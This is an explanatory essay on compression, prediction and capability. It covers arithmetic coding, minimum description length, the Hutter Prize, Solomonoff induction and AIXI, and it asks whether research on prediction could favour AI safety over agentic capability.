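# Compression, capability and whether prediction research can be differentially safe

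## What compression, prediction and capability mean here

Lossless compression means rewriting a file in fewer bits so that a program can later restore the original exactly. Compressors such as ZIP give common patterns short codes and rare patterns long ones. A program that predicts data well can also compress it, because predicting data amounts to knowing which patterns are common and which are rare. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are predictors of this kind. They are trained mostly by predicting the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Researchers call this self-supervised prediction because the right answers come from the text itself, not from human labels.

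Some researchers go further and hold that compressing well and being intelligent are the same thing. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces this view to papers from 1998 and 1999, before modern language models existed.

Suppose a researcher who worries about the dangers of AI has an idea for a new kind of network that predicts text better than current ones and might also be easier to understand. On the strong view, better prediction is more intelligence, so the project would speed up what the researcher worries about, and no advance in prediction could favor safety. Other people doubt that capabilities rise and fall together like this. The LessWrong post *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that some capabilities could help safety more than they hurt it, and that people should consider speeding those up. Who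 is right depends a lot on what "compression" and "capability" mean, and people use both words loosely.

### Code length

Code length is the number of bits needed to record a piece of data exactly. Suppose a model is given the text "the cat sat on the ma" and assigns a probability to every character that might come next. The actual next character is "t". Recording it takes 1 bit if the model gave "t" a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits if the model gave it 1/8. There are eight different strings of 3 bits, enough to pick out one of eight equally likely outcomes. In general, recording an outcome with probability p takes −log₂(p) bits.

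Probabilities multiply along a text, while code lengths add. A character with probability 1/2 followed by one with probability 1/8 has a joint probability of 1/16, and the pair costs 1 + 3 = 4 bits. For a text of n characters:

code length = −log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Each term is the surprisal of one character, in bits, given everything before it. Encoding a character takes no bits if the model gave it a probability of 1 and infinitely many if the model gave it a probability of 0, which is why language models always give every possibility at least a small probability.

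### Entropy, cross-entropy and the gap between them

The number of bits used for any single character depends partly on luck, so the average is more informative. Take a source that produces the letter A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. A model with exactly these probabilities uses 1 bit for an A and 2 bits for a B or a C, an average of 1.5 bits per letter. This average is the entropy of the source. The source coding theorem, published by the mathematician Claude Shannon in 1948, shows that no code that can be decoded unambiguously uses fewer bits per letter on average.

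Now hand the same source to a model with the wrong probabilities: 1/4 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/2 for C. It pays 2 bits for an A, 2 for a B and 1 for a C. The source still produces A half the time, so the average rises to 1.75 bits. That figure is the cross-entropy of the model on the source. The extra 0.25 bits, the price of being wrong, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence for short. With P for the true probabilities and Q for the model's:

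- Entropy: H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)
- Cross-entropy: H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x)
- KL divergence: KL(P‖Q) = H(P, Q) − H(P)

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Developers train a language model by minimizing cross-entropy, which they call the loss and usually state per token. A token is a word or word fragment that the model handles as one unit. Software often uses natural logarithms, which make one unit of loss about 1.44 bits. Changing the model does not change the entropy of the text, so when the expected loss falls, the KL divergence falls by the same amount.

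Nobody knows P for real text, so we can measure a model's cross-entropy on English but can only put bounds on the entropy of English and on the gap between the two. For *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a person guess passages from a book one letter at a time. Given the previous 100 letters, the person guessed the next one correctly on the first try in 80 of 100 cases. From the number of guesses each letter took, Shannon calculated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter when the previous 100 letters are known. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, the figure would be 4.76 bits.

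Language models can play the same game over much longer stretches of text. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) ran four models on text from the web. With 100 characters of context, the models' code lengths fell within Shannon's bounds. The code lengths kept falling slowly out to around 10,000 characters, although Shannon had thought the entropy was levelling off at about 100. Poems took more bits to encode than web pages, and their curve did seem to flatten. Each of these figures is only an upper bound on the true entropy, so a researcher can't tell from a model's loss how much is due to unpredictability in the text and how much better prediction could remove.

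Models split text into tokens differently, so comparing their predictions requires adjusting for token length. Suppose one model's tokens average 4 characters and take 3.2 bits each to encode, while another's average 5 characters and take 3.5 bits. The second model is the better predictor because it uses 0.7 bits per character and the first uses 0.8, even though the first uses fewer bits per token. Huang and colleagues therefore compare models by bits per character, which is the total code length of a text divided by its number of characters.

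### How any predictor becomes a compressor

So far −log₂(p) has only been a rule for counting bits. Shannon's guessing game shows how prediction can produce an actual compressed file. In one run, the person guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly. Shannon wrote a dash for each correct guess and the right letter for each wrong one. The full text can still be recovered, because an "identical twin" of the guesser, who would make exactly the same guesses, could fill in every dash.

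A language model is a much better twin than a person because it is easy to copy and gives a full set of probabilities rather than one guess. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, converts those probabilities into bits. It represents a whole message as an interval of numbers between 0 and 1, and for each letter it multiplies the interval's width by that letter's probability.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of encoding the string AIX with an alphabet of only those three letters. For the first letter, the model gives A a probability of 0.45, I 0.3 and X 0.25. The encoder divides the line from 0 to 1 in those proportions and keeps A's part, from 0 to 0.45, because the first letter is A. After an A, the model's probabilities are 0.2 for A, 0.6 for I and 0.2 for X. The encoder divides the part it kept in these proportions, keeps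 I's share, and then repeats the process for X.

| Letter | Probability, given the letters before | Interval kept | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| A | 0.45 | 0 to 0.45 | 0.45 |
| I | 0.6 | 0.09 to 0.36 | 0.27 |
| X | 0.35 | 0.2655 to 0.36 | 0.0945 |

The final width, 0.0945, is the product of the three probabilities, which is the probability the model assigned to the whole string. The string's code length is −log₂(0.0945), or about 3.4 bits.

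Finally, the encoder names this interval in binary by repeated halving. The digit 0 stands for the lower half of the line, 01 for the upper half of that half, and so on. The digits 0101 stand for the range from 0.3125 to 0.375, which extends past 0.36, the upper end of the interval for AIX. Adding a 0 narrows the range to 0.3125 to 0.34375, which lies wholly inside the interval. The compressed message is therefore 01010, which takes 5 bits, while an ordinary text file would use 24.

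The decoder has the same model and runs the procedure in reverse. It receives 01010 and reads it as the number 0.3125. This falls between 0 and 0.45, so the first letter is A. The decoder asks the model for its probabilities after an A, divides the interval just as the encoder did, and finds 0.3125 in the part that belongs to I. The third division gives X. (The decoder also has to know where to stop, so the message needs either a fixed length or a special end symbol.)

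The 5 bits exceed the code length of 3.4 by 1.6, and the excess is always below 2. If the final interval has width p, the encoder can send the first k binary digits of its midpoint, where k is −log₂(p) rounded up, plus one. The numbers that begin with those digits span at most p/2 and include the midpoint, so they all lie inside the interval. Rounding up adds less than 1 bit, and the additional digit adds exactly 1.

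Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, average this over all the messages that a source might produce. The expected length of the compressed message is then at most H(P) + KL(P‖Q) + 2 bits. The 2 bits are added once per message, whatever its length, so they are negligible for a book. The only other excess over the entropy H(P) is the KL divergence, which is exactly how much worse the model predicts than it could.

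The argument applies to any predictor. Even a table of letter frequencies would give correct files, but they would be rather long, and a better predictor would make them shorter. Delétang and colleagues compressed the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia dump. The standard program gzip reduced them to 32.3% of their original size. Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, reduced them to 8.9% with arithmetic coding, even though it worked on separate chunks of only 2,048 bytes. Because the coding step is so close to perfect, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) puts it, the result depends almost entirely on the quality of the predictions.

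The 8.9% leaves out the size of the model, which the decoder also needs and which is far larger than the file. Whether and how to count the model's size is a question for the theory of minimum description length. Another practical problem is that the decoder's model must produce exactly the same predictions as the encoder's. Two graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, and Adler and Tang (2026), in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, point out that a tiny mismatch can make the decoder get a token wrong. The wrong token then changes the context for every later prediction, which corrupts the rest of the message. Their coding scheme tolerates small mismatches but makes the file somewhat longer. These mismatches are an engineering problem and don't affect the theorem.

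### Base models and post-training

Chatbots do more than predict text because developers train them in stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a current version of this process. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data and much longer stretches of text. A model with only this kind of training is called a base model. Post-training then improves the model in selected domains, in this case especially on long tasks that it has to carry out step by step.

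A base model treats an instruction as text to continue. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows this by comparing a base model with a post-trained version. A base model asked to write a poem about rain may well reply with more requests for poems, as though the instruction came from a list of school exercises. Developers change this behavior first with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of instructions with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more probable.

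After fine-tuning, the mathematics of compression describes a model less well. Huang and colleagues left fine-tuned models out of their main comparison because these models no longer predict arbitrary text, only structured exchanges of queries and responses, and so are no longer general-purpose compressors. Claims about compression apply most clearly to base models, whereas most of the worry about AI concerns post-trained models.

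### Capability, agentic capability and interpretability

Capability is how well a system performs tasks, whatever goals it has, if any. For example, the benchmark HumanEval measures the ability to write short Python functions that pass a set of tests.

Agentic capability is the ability to choose and carry out sequences of actions that bring about an outcome. In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, the system gets a real software project with a reported fault and has to find the cause among many files and fix it. The line between agentic and plain capability is blurry, since a long proof also takes many steps. But agentic steps change something outside the model, and each next step has to take account of what happened.

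Interpretability is how well people can understand the computation inside a model. For example, a small piece of a network would be interpretable if a researcher could identify it as the piece that keeps track of an open bracket until the model closes it, and could correctly predict which mistakes the model would make without it. Interpretability depends partly on people and their tools, so it need not rise or fall with the model's performance.

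### Three claims that people run together

The strong view from the beginning, on which no work on prediction can favor safety, rests on three separate claims:

1. Prediction is compression: a better predictor makes shorter files.
2. Compression is capability: a model that makes shorter files is better at tasks.
3. Capability is agency: a system that is better at tasks is also better at bringing about outcomes through its own actions.

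Whether prediction research can be differentially safe depends on how compression, capability and agency are related. If compression can improve without capability improving, some advances in prediction might leave a model no better at anything people care about. A predictor might also become very useful, including to safety researchers, without becoming much better at acting in the world, if capability can grow without agency.

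It is a theorem that a predictor can be turned into a compressor. Turning a compressor into a predictor requires further conditions. The theorem is about file sizes, not intelligence, and it applies to a table of letter frequencies as much as to the best language model.

The claim that compression is capability is empirical and fairly well supported. Huang and colleagues compared 31 public models and found that average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each area they tested. Whether the relationship is linear in general is disputed. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) reopens the question for code, objecting that earlier work treated code as a kind of natural language even though it has a strict syntax and formally defined abstractions.

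The step from capability to agency is the easiest one to miss, because it can be built into a definition of intelligence. Huang and colleagues cite the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, who defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. But they measured scores on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics, with inputs of at most 2,048 tokens. Those scores are a reasonable measure of capability, but the benchmarks involve very little acting in an environment, so the −0.95 correlation isn't evidence about agents.

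Agency may come largely from outside pre-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that pre-training includes almost no examples of agents at work, and that the quick measures its developers tried on base models did not reliably predict how the models performed after post-training. Efforts to improve AI capabilities also increasingly focus on post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's account of that year's International AI Safety Report.

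On the other hand, the same developers raised one model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, from 11.7 to 15.7 by adding 280 billion tokens of mid-training before the same fine-tuning. So training before the post-training stage can also make a model a better agent. But the developers designed this mid-training to prepare models for agentic work, so the gain may owe more to the training data than to any general improvement in the model's predictions.

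## Minimum description length and the Hutter Prize

Llama 2 7B can compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but decompressing it requires the same model. The model's 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is 14 times the size of the original file. Two people who both have the model and send each other a lot of text can ignore its size. The model's size matters when the size of the compressed file is supposed to measure how much structure a program has found in one particular text. Otherwise, a program could cheat by storing a copy of the text in the decompressor and printing it when given an empty archive, which would reduce the compressed file to 0 bytes without finding any structure.

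### Charging for the model

The information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed a remedy in 1978, the principle of minimum description length, or MDL. Under this principle, a modeler chooses the model with the smallest total of

L(model) + L(data given model)

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the model. The second is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the model's predictions. Researchers call this a two-part code because the sender transmits the model first and then the data encoded with it.

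Shannon's 1951 paper provides a good example. In English written with 26 letters and a space, a character takes about 4.03 bits to encode if the predictor uses only how common each character is, 3.32 bits if it also uses the previous character, and 3.1 bits if it uses the previous two. Each predictor is a table of probabilities, with 27 entries in the simplest case, 27 × 27 = 729 in the next and 27 × 27 × 27 = 19,683 in the largest. Suppose that every entry takes 10 bits to write down and the text is 100,000 characters long.

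| Characters of context | Bits for the table | Bits for the text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 | 403,000 | 403,270 |
| 1 | 7,290 | 332,000 | 339,290 |
| 2 | 196,830 | 310,000 | 506,830 |

The largest table predicts best, but its total description is much longer than the middle one's. It saves 22,000 bits on the text and takes 189,540 more bits to write down. With a million characters of text, it would save 220,000 bits and have the shorter total, at 3,296,830 bits compared with 3,327,290. The best model size therefore depends on how much data there is to compress.

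The Hutter Prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, describes two extremes. A model that gives the file a probability of 1 encodes it in 0 bits but has to contain the whole file. A model that assigns every possible file the same probability takes almost no space but compresses nothing. Good models lie in between. The score has to count the model's full length. If it counted only half, the model that memorized the file would win, because its copy of the file would add only half as many bits to the score.

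### Text, images and sound

Experiments by Delétang and colleagues, presented at a conference in 2024, show how much counting the model's size can matter. They used three one-gigabyte datasets, cut into short chunks: the Wikipedia text, small grayscale patches of photographs from ImageNet, and recordings of people reading aloud from LibriSpeech. Their largest model was Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Because it accepts only text, they converted the bytes of the images and recordings into text characters. A byte has 256 possible values and the basic character set has only 128, so they stored the leftover bit separately.

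| Data | Standard compressor | Chinchilla 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 32.3% (gzip) | 8.3% |
| Images | 58.5% (PNG) | 43.4% |
| Speech | 30.3% (FLAC) | 16.4% |

Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, compressed images better than PNG and sound better than FLAC, even though those formats were designed for images and sound. Its text result is slightly less impressive, because its training data included Wikipedia and it may have memorized some of it. Memorization is a less likely explanation for the results on photographs and speech, where the model seems to have picked up regularities within each chunk as it processed it.

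Delétang and colleagues then included each model's parameters in the compressed size. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so counting them raised its result on the Wikipedia file from 8.3% of the original size to about 14,008%. The researchers also trained small networks on the first tenth of that file. The largest, with 3.2 million parameters, compressed the text to about 17%, and counting its parameters added less than one percentage point. That was still better than gzip, but the network made image and speech files bigger.

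When the model's size is included, Chinchilla compresses almost 800 times worse than a tiny network that is useless outside text, yet nobody would say Chinchilla is less capable. So anyone who holds that compression is capability must either leave the model's size out or find another way to account for it. Huang and colleagues left it out, since bits per character measure only the quality of the predictions.

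### Paying for learning as the data arrive

Prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential") is another way to account for the model when measuring description length. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained model and train it on the data as they go, so the sender transmits no parameters.

A program can predict a string of As and Bs by counting. It starts with a count of 1 for each letter and adds 1 to a letter's count each time that letter appears. If the string is AAAAAAAA, the first A has a probability of 1/2 and takes 1 bit to encode. The counts are now 2 and 1, so the second A has a probability of 2/3 and takes 0.58 bits. The third takes 0.42 and the eighth only 0.17, for a total of 3.17 bits across all eight letters. The first few letters take the most bits because the counts are based on little data. At each step the decoder has already decoded every earlier letter,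 so it can keep the same counts, and the program doesn't have to send a table of frequencies.

A neural network can work the same way:

1. Both sides run a short program that creates the network, with identical starting values for its parameters.
2. The sender's network predicts the next stretch of data, and the sender encodes that stretch using the predictions.
3. The sender trains the network on the stretch it has just encoded.
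4. The receiver decodes the stretch and trains its own copy in exactly the same way, so that the two networks stay identical.

The total is the sum, over all the data, of

−log₂ p(xₜ | a model trained on x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

This sum is the area under the graph of the network's loss against the amount of data it has seen. The area is small if the network learns quickly. The contest's organizers point out that memorizing doesn't help, because the network makes each prediction before it has trained on the answer.

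The two codes can give very different description lengths for the same large network. *tufazip* (Tommy He, 2026) describes a compressor built on a Transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, with 163 million parameters. Sending the finished network at two bytes per parameter would take 326 megabytes, about a third of the size of the Wikipedia file, before any of the text was sent. The program instead trains the network while it compresses, and its complete output, including the decoder, is 105.39 megabytes.

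Tufazip mixes the two methods. It starts from a smaller, pretrained network of 34 million parameters, which its developer compressed to 4.33 megabytes, or about 1 bit per parameter, and counted in the total. A network's size in bits therefore depends partly on how much work went into encoding it, and a poor score under a two-part code may only mean that the code is wasteful.

Prequential coding saves bits by using more computation, since the receiver has to repeat all of the training. Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* that tufazip takes about a week on two expensive data-center chips, Nvidia B200s, to compress or decompress the file.

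### The Hutter Prize

The Wikipedia file in all these experiments is called enwik9. It is well known largely because of Marcus Hutter, who since 2006 has offered money to anyone who can compress Wikipedia better than the last winner. The contest began with a 100-megabyte file, enwik8, and a fund of €50,000. In 2020 Hutter switched to enwik9, which is ten times larger, and raised the fund to €500,000.

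The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* gives Hutter's reasoning that intelligence is hard to define, but file sizes can be measured exactly. A compressor has to find regularities, which is difficult and useful. For example, someone who sees no pattern in a string of a thousand digits can't shorten or continue it, but could do both after recognizing the digits of π. Wikipedia covers a great deal of human knowledge, so the best possible compressor of it would have to be very smart.

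They also give a passage, about web pages, that has twelve words missing. Simple pattern matching can fill some of the gaps, but in one sentence the missing word is the number of "types" listed after it, so a reader has to count them to fill in "two". The more a reader understands, the more words an editor can delete without losing anything.

In Hutter's full theory of intelligence, compression supplies a good model of the world, and a separate theory of decisions is needed to turn that model into good actions. Winning the Hutter Prize requires only the model. So even on Hutter's own account, a record at compressing enwik9 is not yet a step from capability to agency.

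The Hutter Prize rules work like a strict two-part code. An entrant submits a compressor and the self-extracting archive it produces, and is scored on their combined size. The programs can't use a graphics processor, the network or outside files such as dictionaries, and they are limited to 10 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of disk space. The time limit is 70,000 hours divided by the machine's score on a standard speed test, or about 49 hours on a single core of the organizers' Windows laptop.

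An entry of size S that beats the previous record L earns €500,000 × (L − S)/L if the improvement is at least 1%. The fund doesn't shrink after a payment. Entrants must publish their source code, and the public has at least 30 days to comment before Hutter pays.

| Date | Program | Entrants | Total size in bytes | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | phda9 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 116,673,681 | starting point |
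| May 2021 | starlit | Artemiy Margaritov | 115,352,938 | €9,000 |
| July 2023 | fast cmix | Saurabh Kumar | 114,156,155 | €5,187 |
| Feb. 2024 | fx-cmix | Kaido Orav | 112,578,322 | €6,911 |
| Sept. 2024 | fx2-cmix | Kaido Orav, Byron Knoll | 110,793,128 | €7,950 |
| June 2026 | cmix-lex | Ibrahim Marcouch, Kaido Orav | 109,671,639 | €5,050 |
| July 2026 | cmix-obias | David Freelan | 108,521,870 | €5,240 |
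| July 2026 | fx2-cmix-T | Vladimir Ivanov | 100,424,672 | €37,300 |

Ivanov's entry holds the record. It cut the total by 7.5%, although Hutter had expected improvements of at most about 1% a year for the next two decades. The next winner will need to get below roughly 99.4 million bytes. The record is 0.80 bits per byte of the file, within the range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter that Shannon estimated for people. At 0.6 bits per byte, the file would take 75 megabytes, and the organizers think machines may eventually do better. The theoretical limit is the file's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it, which nobody can compute.

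### Whether the winners have any general ability

The rules let an entrant write a program that works on enwik9 and fails on every other file, so the winning entries may have learned a lot about this file and little about anything else. In the lecture slides *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) asks whether the better entries are learning syntax, semantics or just formatting, and suspects the recent ones of overfitting to enwik9.

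The winning entries give grounds for the suspicion. Most of those in the table belong to one family of programs, which blend the predictions of many small models and keep adjusting the blend. *fx2-cmix* won the 2024 prize with changes that included some language processing, but also a special transformation for Wikipedia's format and a new order for the articles. *cmix-obias* made its predecessor 76% faster through 15 optimizations and used the time saved to run a bigger neural component. It also includes 23,002 bytes of pretrained parameters. Much of this work, though skilled, is about fitting more computation into two days on a laptop.

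The organizers reply that tuning can produce only limited gains. Typical decompressors are under 100 kilobytes, too small to hold much of a gigabyte file, so the large gains have to come from programs that learn the rules of language from the text itself. Such programs would compress other texts well too. About a quarter of the file is tables, links and markup, but the organizers say that people wrote those as well and that the remaining three quarters are hard enough.

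The size limit rules out plain memorizing, but an entry can still learn many small regularities in Wikipedia's markup, and the contest never tests it on any other text. A record is therefore good evidence of skill at predicting enwik9, but it doesn't show how much of that skill would carry over to other data.

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on Gwern's website, finds that the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years. It suggests that the most lasting contribution may be the contest's two files, which other researchers use as convenient tests. Bowery (2024), one of the organizers, points out in *Kaido Orav's fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!* that winners have been predicting the next token since 2006, long before it became fashionable. That's true, and it speaks well of Hutter's judgment about which task mattered. But it doesn't show that the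 contest led to the language models that came later, which look very little like the winning programs.

Better evidence that finding short descriptions can produce some problem-solving comes from outside the contest. ARC-AGI is a series of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. Its organizer, ARC Prize, gave a 2025 paper award to CompressARC, a neural network that searches for a short description of each puzzle on its own. With no pretraining or outside data, CompressARC solved roughly 20 to 34% of the first set of puzzles and about 4% of the harder second set. Another small network, which won first place with a different method, did better, solving about 45% and 8%.

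### Why large language models do not win

The record entry now totals about 100 megabytes. Parameters count toward an entry's size, so one with more than 100 megabytes of them can't beat the record, however well it predicts. Even a small language model is many times that size.

The essay on Gwern's website calculates how much text a larger model must compress before its savings cover its extra size. Suppose one model is a terabyte larger than another and saves 0.01 bits on every byte of text. The extra terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the larger model breaks even after 800 terabytes. A one-gigabyte test is far too small for this, and its scoring rates a model like GPT-5 as "stupider than a cat". Counting a model's size prevents cheating, but it also excludes the models in which prediction has led to the most capability.

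The organizers know this and defend the rule. They argue that a network trained on the whole internet has probably seen the test text, and that a secret test set can always leak. For large networks they recommend prequential training, in which the parameters don't count toward the compressed size. They concede that big Transformers trained this way have achieved excellent results on enwik9, but say these models are too slow for the contest.

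The Hutter Prize limits computing because its organizers want to reward ideas rather than budgets. One of their most successful contestants had no computer with a gigabyte of memory, and the nearest machine with even half that was a 20-minute bicycle ride away. The organizers exclude graphics processors because these chips suit algorithms that do many identical operations at once, and a good idea that doesn't fit this pattern would look worse than it is.

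Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs on the same file as the Hutter Prize and also counts the decompressor, but sets no hardware limits. In March 2026 the leader was nncp, a Transformer that learns as it compresses, with 107,261,318 bytes. The runner-up was cmix, the ancestor of most prize winners, with 108,244,767. Cmix took about a week and 31 gigabytes of memory, so it would have broken the prize's limits too.

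The Transformer's lead was under 1%, and it didn't last. Downing reports that by November 2026 a dozen hybrid compressors had scored better than tufazip, and none of them relied on a neural network alone. Ivanov's prize entry is also about 5 megabytes smaller than tufazip's result. On one gigabyte of text, when the predictions a network makes while learning count towards its score from the first byte, large networks are competitive but not dominant. They have a great advantage when they can learn from thousands of times more text.

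The essay on Gwern's website proposes a contest in which entrants could train on anything, and the organizers would score their models on edits that people make to Wikipedia afterwards. Nobody can memorize text that doesn't exist yet, so the score wouldn't need to count the size of the model. Every entrant would also receive the current champion's predictions and would earn points only by improving on them. Such a contest would measure prediction directly, but it would no longer reward the shortest total description.

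### Why the compression has to be lossless

People remember roughly what an encyclopedia said, not its exact wording. Someone who can explain an article in their own words has arguably understood it better than someone who can recite it. A lossless compressor must reproduce every typo and stray comma, which looks like a waste of effort.

The organizers answer that the text is very clean, with few spelling mistakes, and that any noise adds about the same amount to every entrant's compressed file, so it doesn't change who wins. It's also hard to say in advance what counts as noise. For example, German keyboards swap the Y and Z keys of English ones, so a program that detected which articles tend to contain that kind of typo would have found real information about who wrote them. Anyone with a good lossy compressor can still enter it by adding a list of corrections that restores the exact text.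 The organizers accept that brains are probably lossy, but the contest isn't meant to imitate human memory.

The point about noise is a good defense of the ranking, because if every entrant needs the same million bits to encode typos, the best predictor of everything else still comes first. The list of corrections is less of a concession than it sounds. A program that restated each article perfectly in other words would need corrections for nearly every sentence, so it would score terribly however well it captured the content. Lossless scoring also gives every bit the same value. Saving a thousand bits by predicting where Wikipedia's editors put their brackets shrinks the file as much as saving a thousand bits by predicting how an argument will end.

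## The theoretical argument that better prediction is greater intelligence

The Hutter Prize pays for saved bits because of a theory that Hutter began publishing in 2000, six years before the contest started. The theory describes a perfect predictor and then builds a perfect agent around it. The argument from there to language models goes roughly like this:

1. The simplest explanations that fit the past are the best guide to the future, and an explanation is simple if a short computer program can express it.
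2. A predictor that considers every program, and trusts the short ones most, will learn any pattern that a computer could produce.
3. An agent that plans its actions with this predictor is as intelligent as an agent can be.
4. Real predictors get closer to this ideal as their code lengths fall, so they get closer to its intelligence as well.

The ideal predictor has been proved to learn any computable pattern. Whether an agent built on it is maximally intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence. Nobody has proved that the results for the ideal predictor carry over to real ones, which is the step that matters most for language models.

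### Kolmogorov complexity

In symbols, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string, the length of its shortest program, is:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here x is the string, p is a program written in bits, and U is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) compares two numbers of a thousand digits each. One is all 9s, which a one-line loop can print. The other is random, so a program has to contain the digits themselves to print it, which takes about 3,320 bits.

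The value of K depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. One universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so switching machines raises a string's complexity by at most the interpreter's length. If the interpreter takes 5,000 bits, the increase is at most 5,000 bits, whether the string is a sentence or a library.

No program can compute K for every string. Finding the shortest program would mean testing all the shorter ones, but some of them run forever, and no general method can identify all of those that do.

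### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, turned the preference for short programs into a method of prediction. Imagine flipping a coin to fill U's input with random bits and then running whatever program results. Any particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Solomonoff's prior, M(x), is the probability that the output begins with x:

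M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

The sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, except those that only add unused bits to a shorter program. The probability that the next symbol is b is then M(xb) / M(x).

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a test question in which people must continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces these four numbers for k from 1 to 4, and gives 58 next. If the program for the even numbers takes 20 bits and the program for the formula takes 60, M gives the even numbers 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as much weight.

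The main result about M follows almost directly from code length. Suppose a program of K bits prints an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. That program alone contributes 2^(−K) to M(x) for every opening stretch x of the sequence, however long. M(x) therefore never falls below 2^(−K), and the code length −log₂ M(x) never rises above K bits. Each time M assigns the true next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the code length grows by at least 1 bit, so this can happen at most K times in the whole sequence.

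The *Treatise* states the bound in a slightly different form:

Σₜ (1 − M(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)) ≤ K ln 2

The left side is the total probability that M assigns to anything other than the true next bit, summed over the whole sequence. The factor ln 2, about 0.69, appears because 1 − m is never greater than −ln m. For a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most 693, so M must eventually assign the true next bit a probability close to 1.

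Many sources are partly random, and no method can predict the flips of a fair coin. Solomonoff's more general bound, published in 1978, therefore compares M with μ, the true probabilities:

Σₜ E[(M(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − μ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))²] ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + O(1)

E is the average over the sequences that the source might produce, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the true probabilities, and O(1) is a constant. The squared errors in M's probabilities therefore add up to a finite total, even if the sequence never ends. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

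M also learns efficiently from experience. If a source repeats one image forever, and the image has a complexity of about a million bits, the original bound allows about a million errors. But once M has seen a single copy of the image, the remaining program is just "repeat that", so M will make few further errors.

The theorem assumes only that some program describes the world's probabilities. However, its guarantee is useful only when K(μ) is small compared with the amount of data. If the shortest program that describes a text's probabilities is a trillion bits long, the bound allows roughly a trillion mistakes.

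### AIXI

M only makes predictions. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) extends it to an agent that also acts. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

If the agent knows exactly how the environment works, and has unlimited computing power, this is easy. It can go through every possible course of action and pick the best. Hutter's idea was to replace the known environment with Solomonoff's weighted mixture of all possible ones. The result is AIXI, which chooses its action at step t as follows:

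aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−length(q))

- aₜ is the action at step t, and m is the last step of the agent's life.
- eₜ is what comes back from the environment at step t, consisting of an observation and the reward rₜ.
- q is a program that represents one possible environment. The last sum covers every q that outputs e₁ … eₘ when it receives the actions a₁ … aₘ, so it drops any environment that conflicts with the agent's experience.
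- Each Σ(e) adds up the possible responses, and each max picks the best action at a later step. The argmax at the front returns the action that leads to the highest total.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The sum over programs gives each possible future a weight, the bracket adds up the rewards in that future, and the alternating sums and maximums work back to the best action now.

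### Universal intelligence

To say that AIXI is the most intelligent agent, one needs a measure of intelligence. Hutter's definition, in terms of goals and environments, condenses many that psychologists had proposed. Legg and Hutter put it into mathematical form:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π, where π is a rule for choosing actions given everything that has happened so far.
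- μ is now an environment. The sum covers all the computable environments in which the total reward can't exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit of complexity halves its weight.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.

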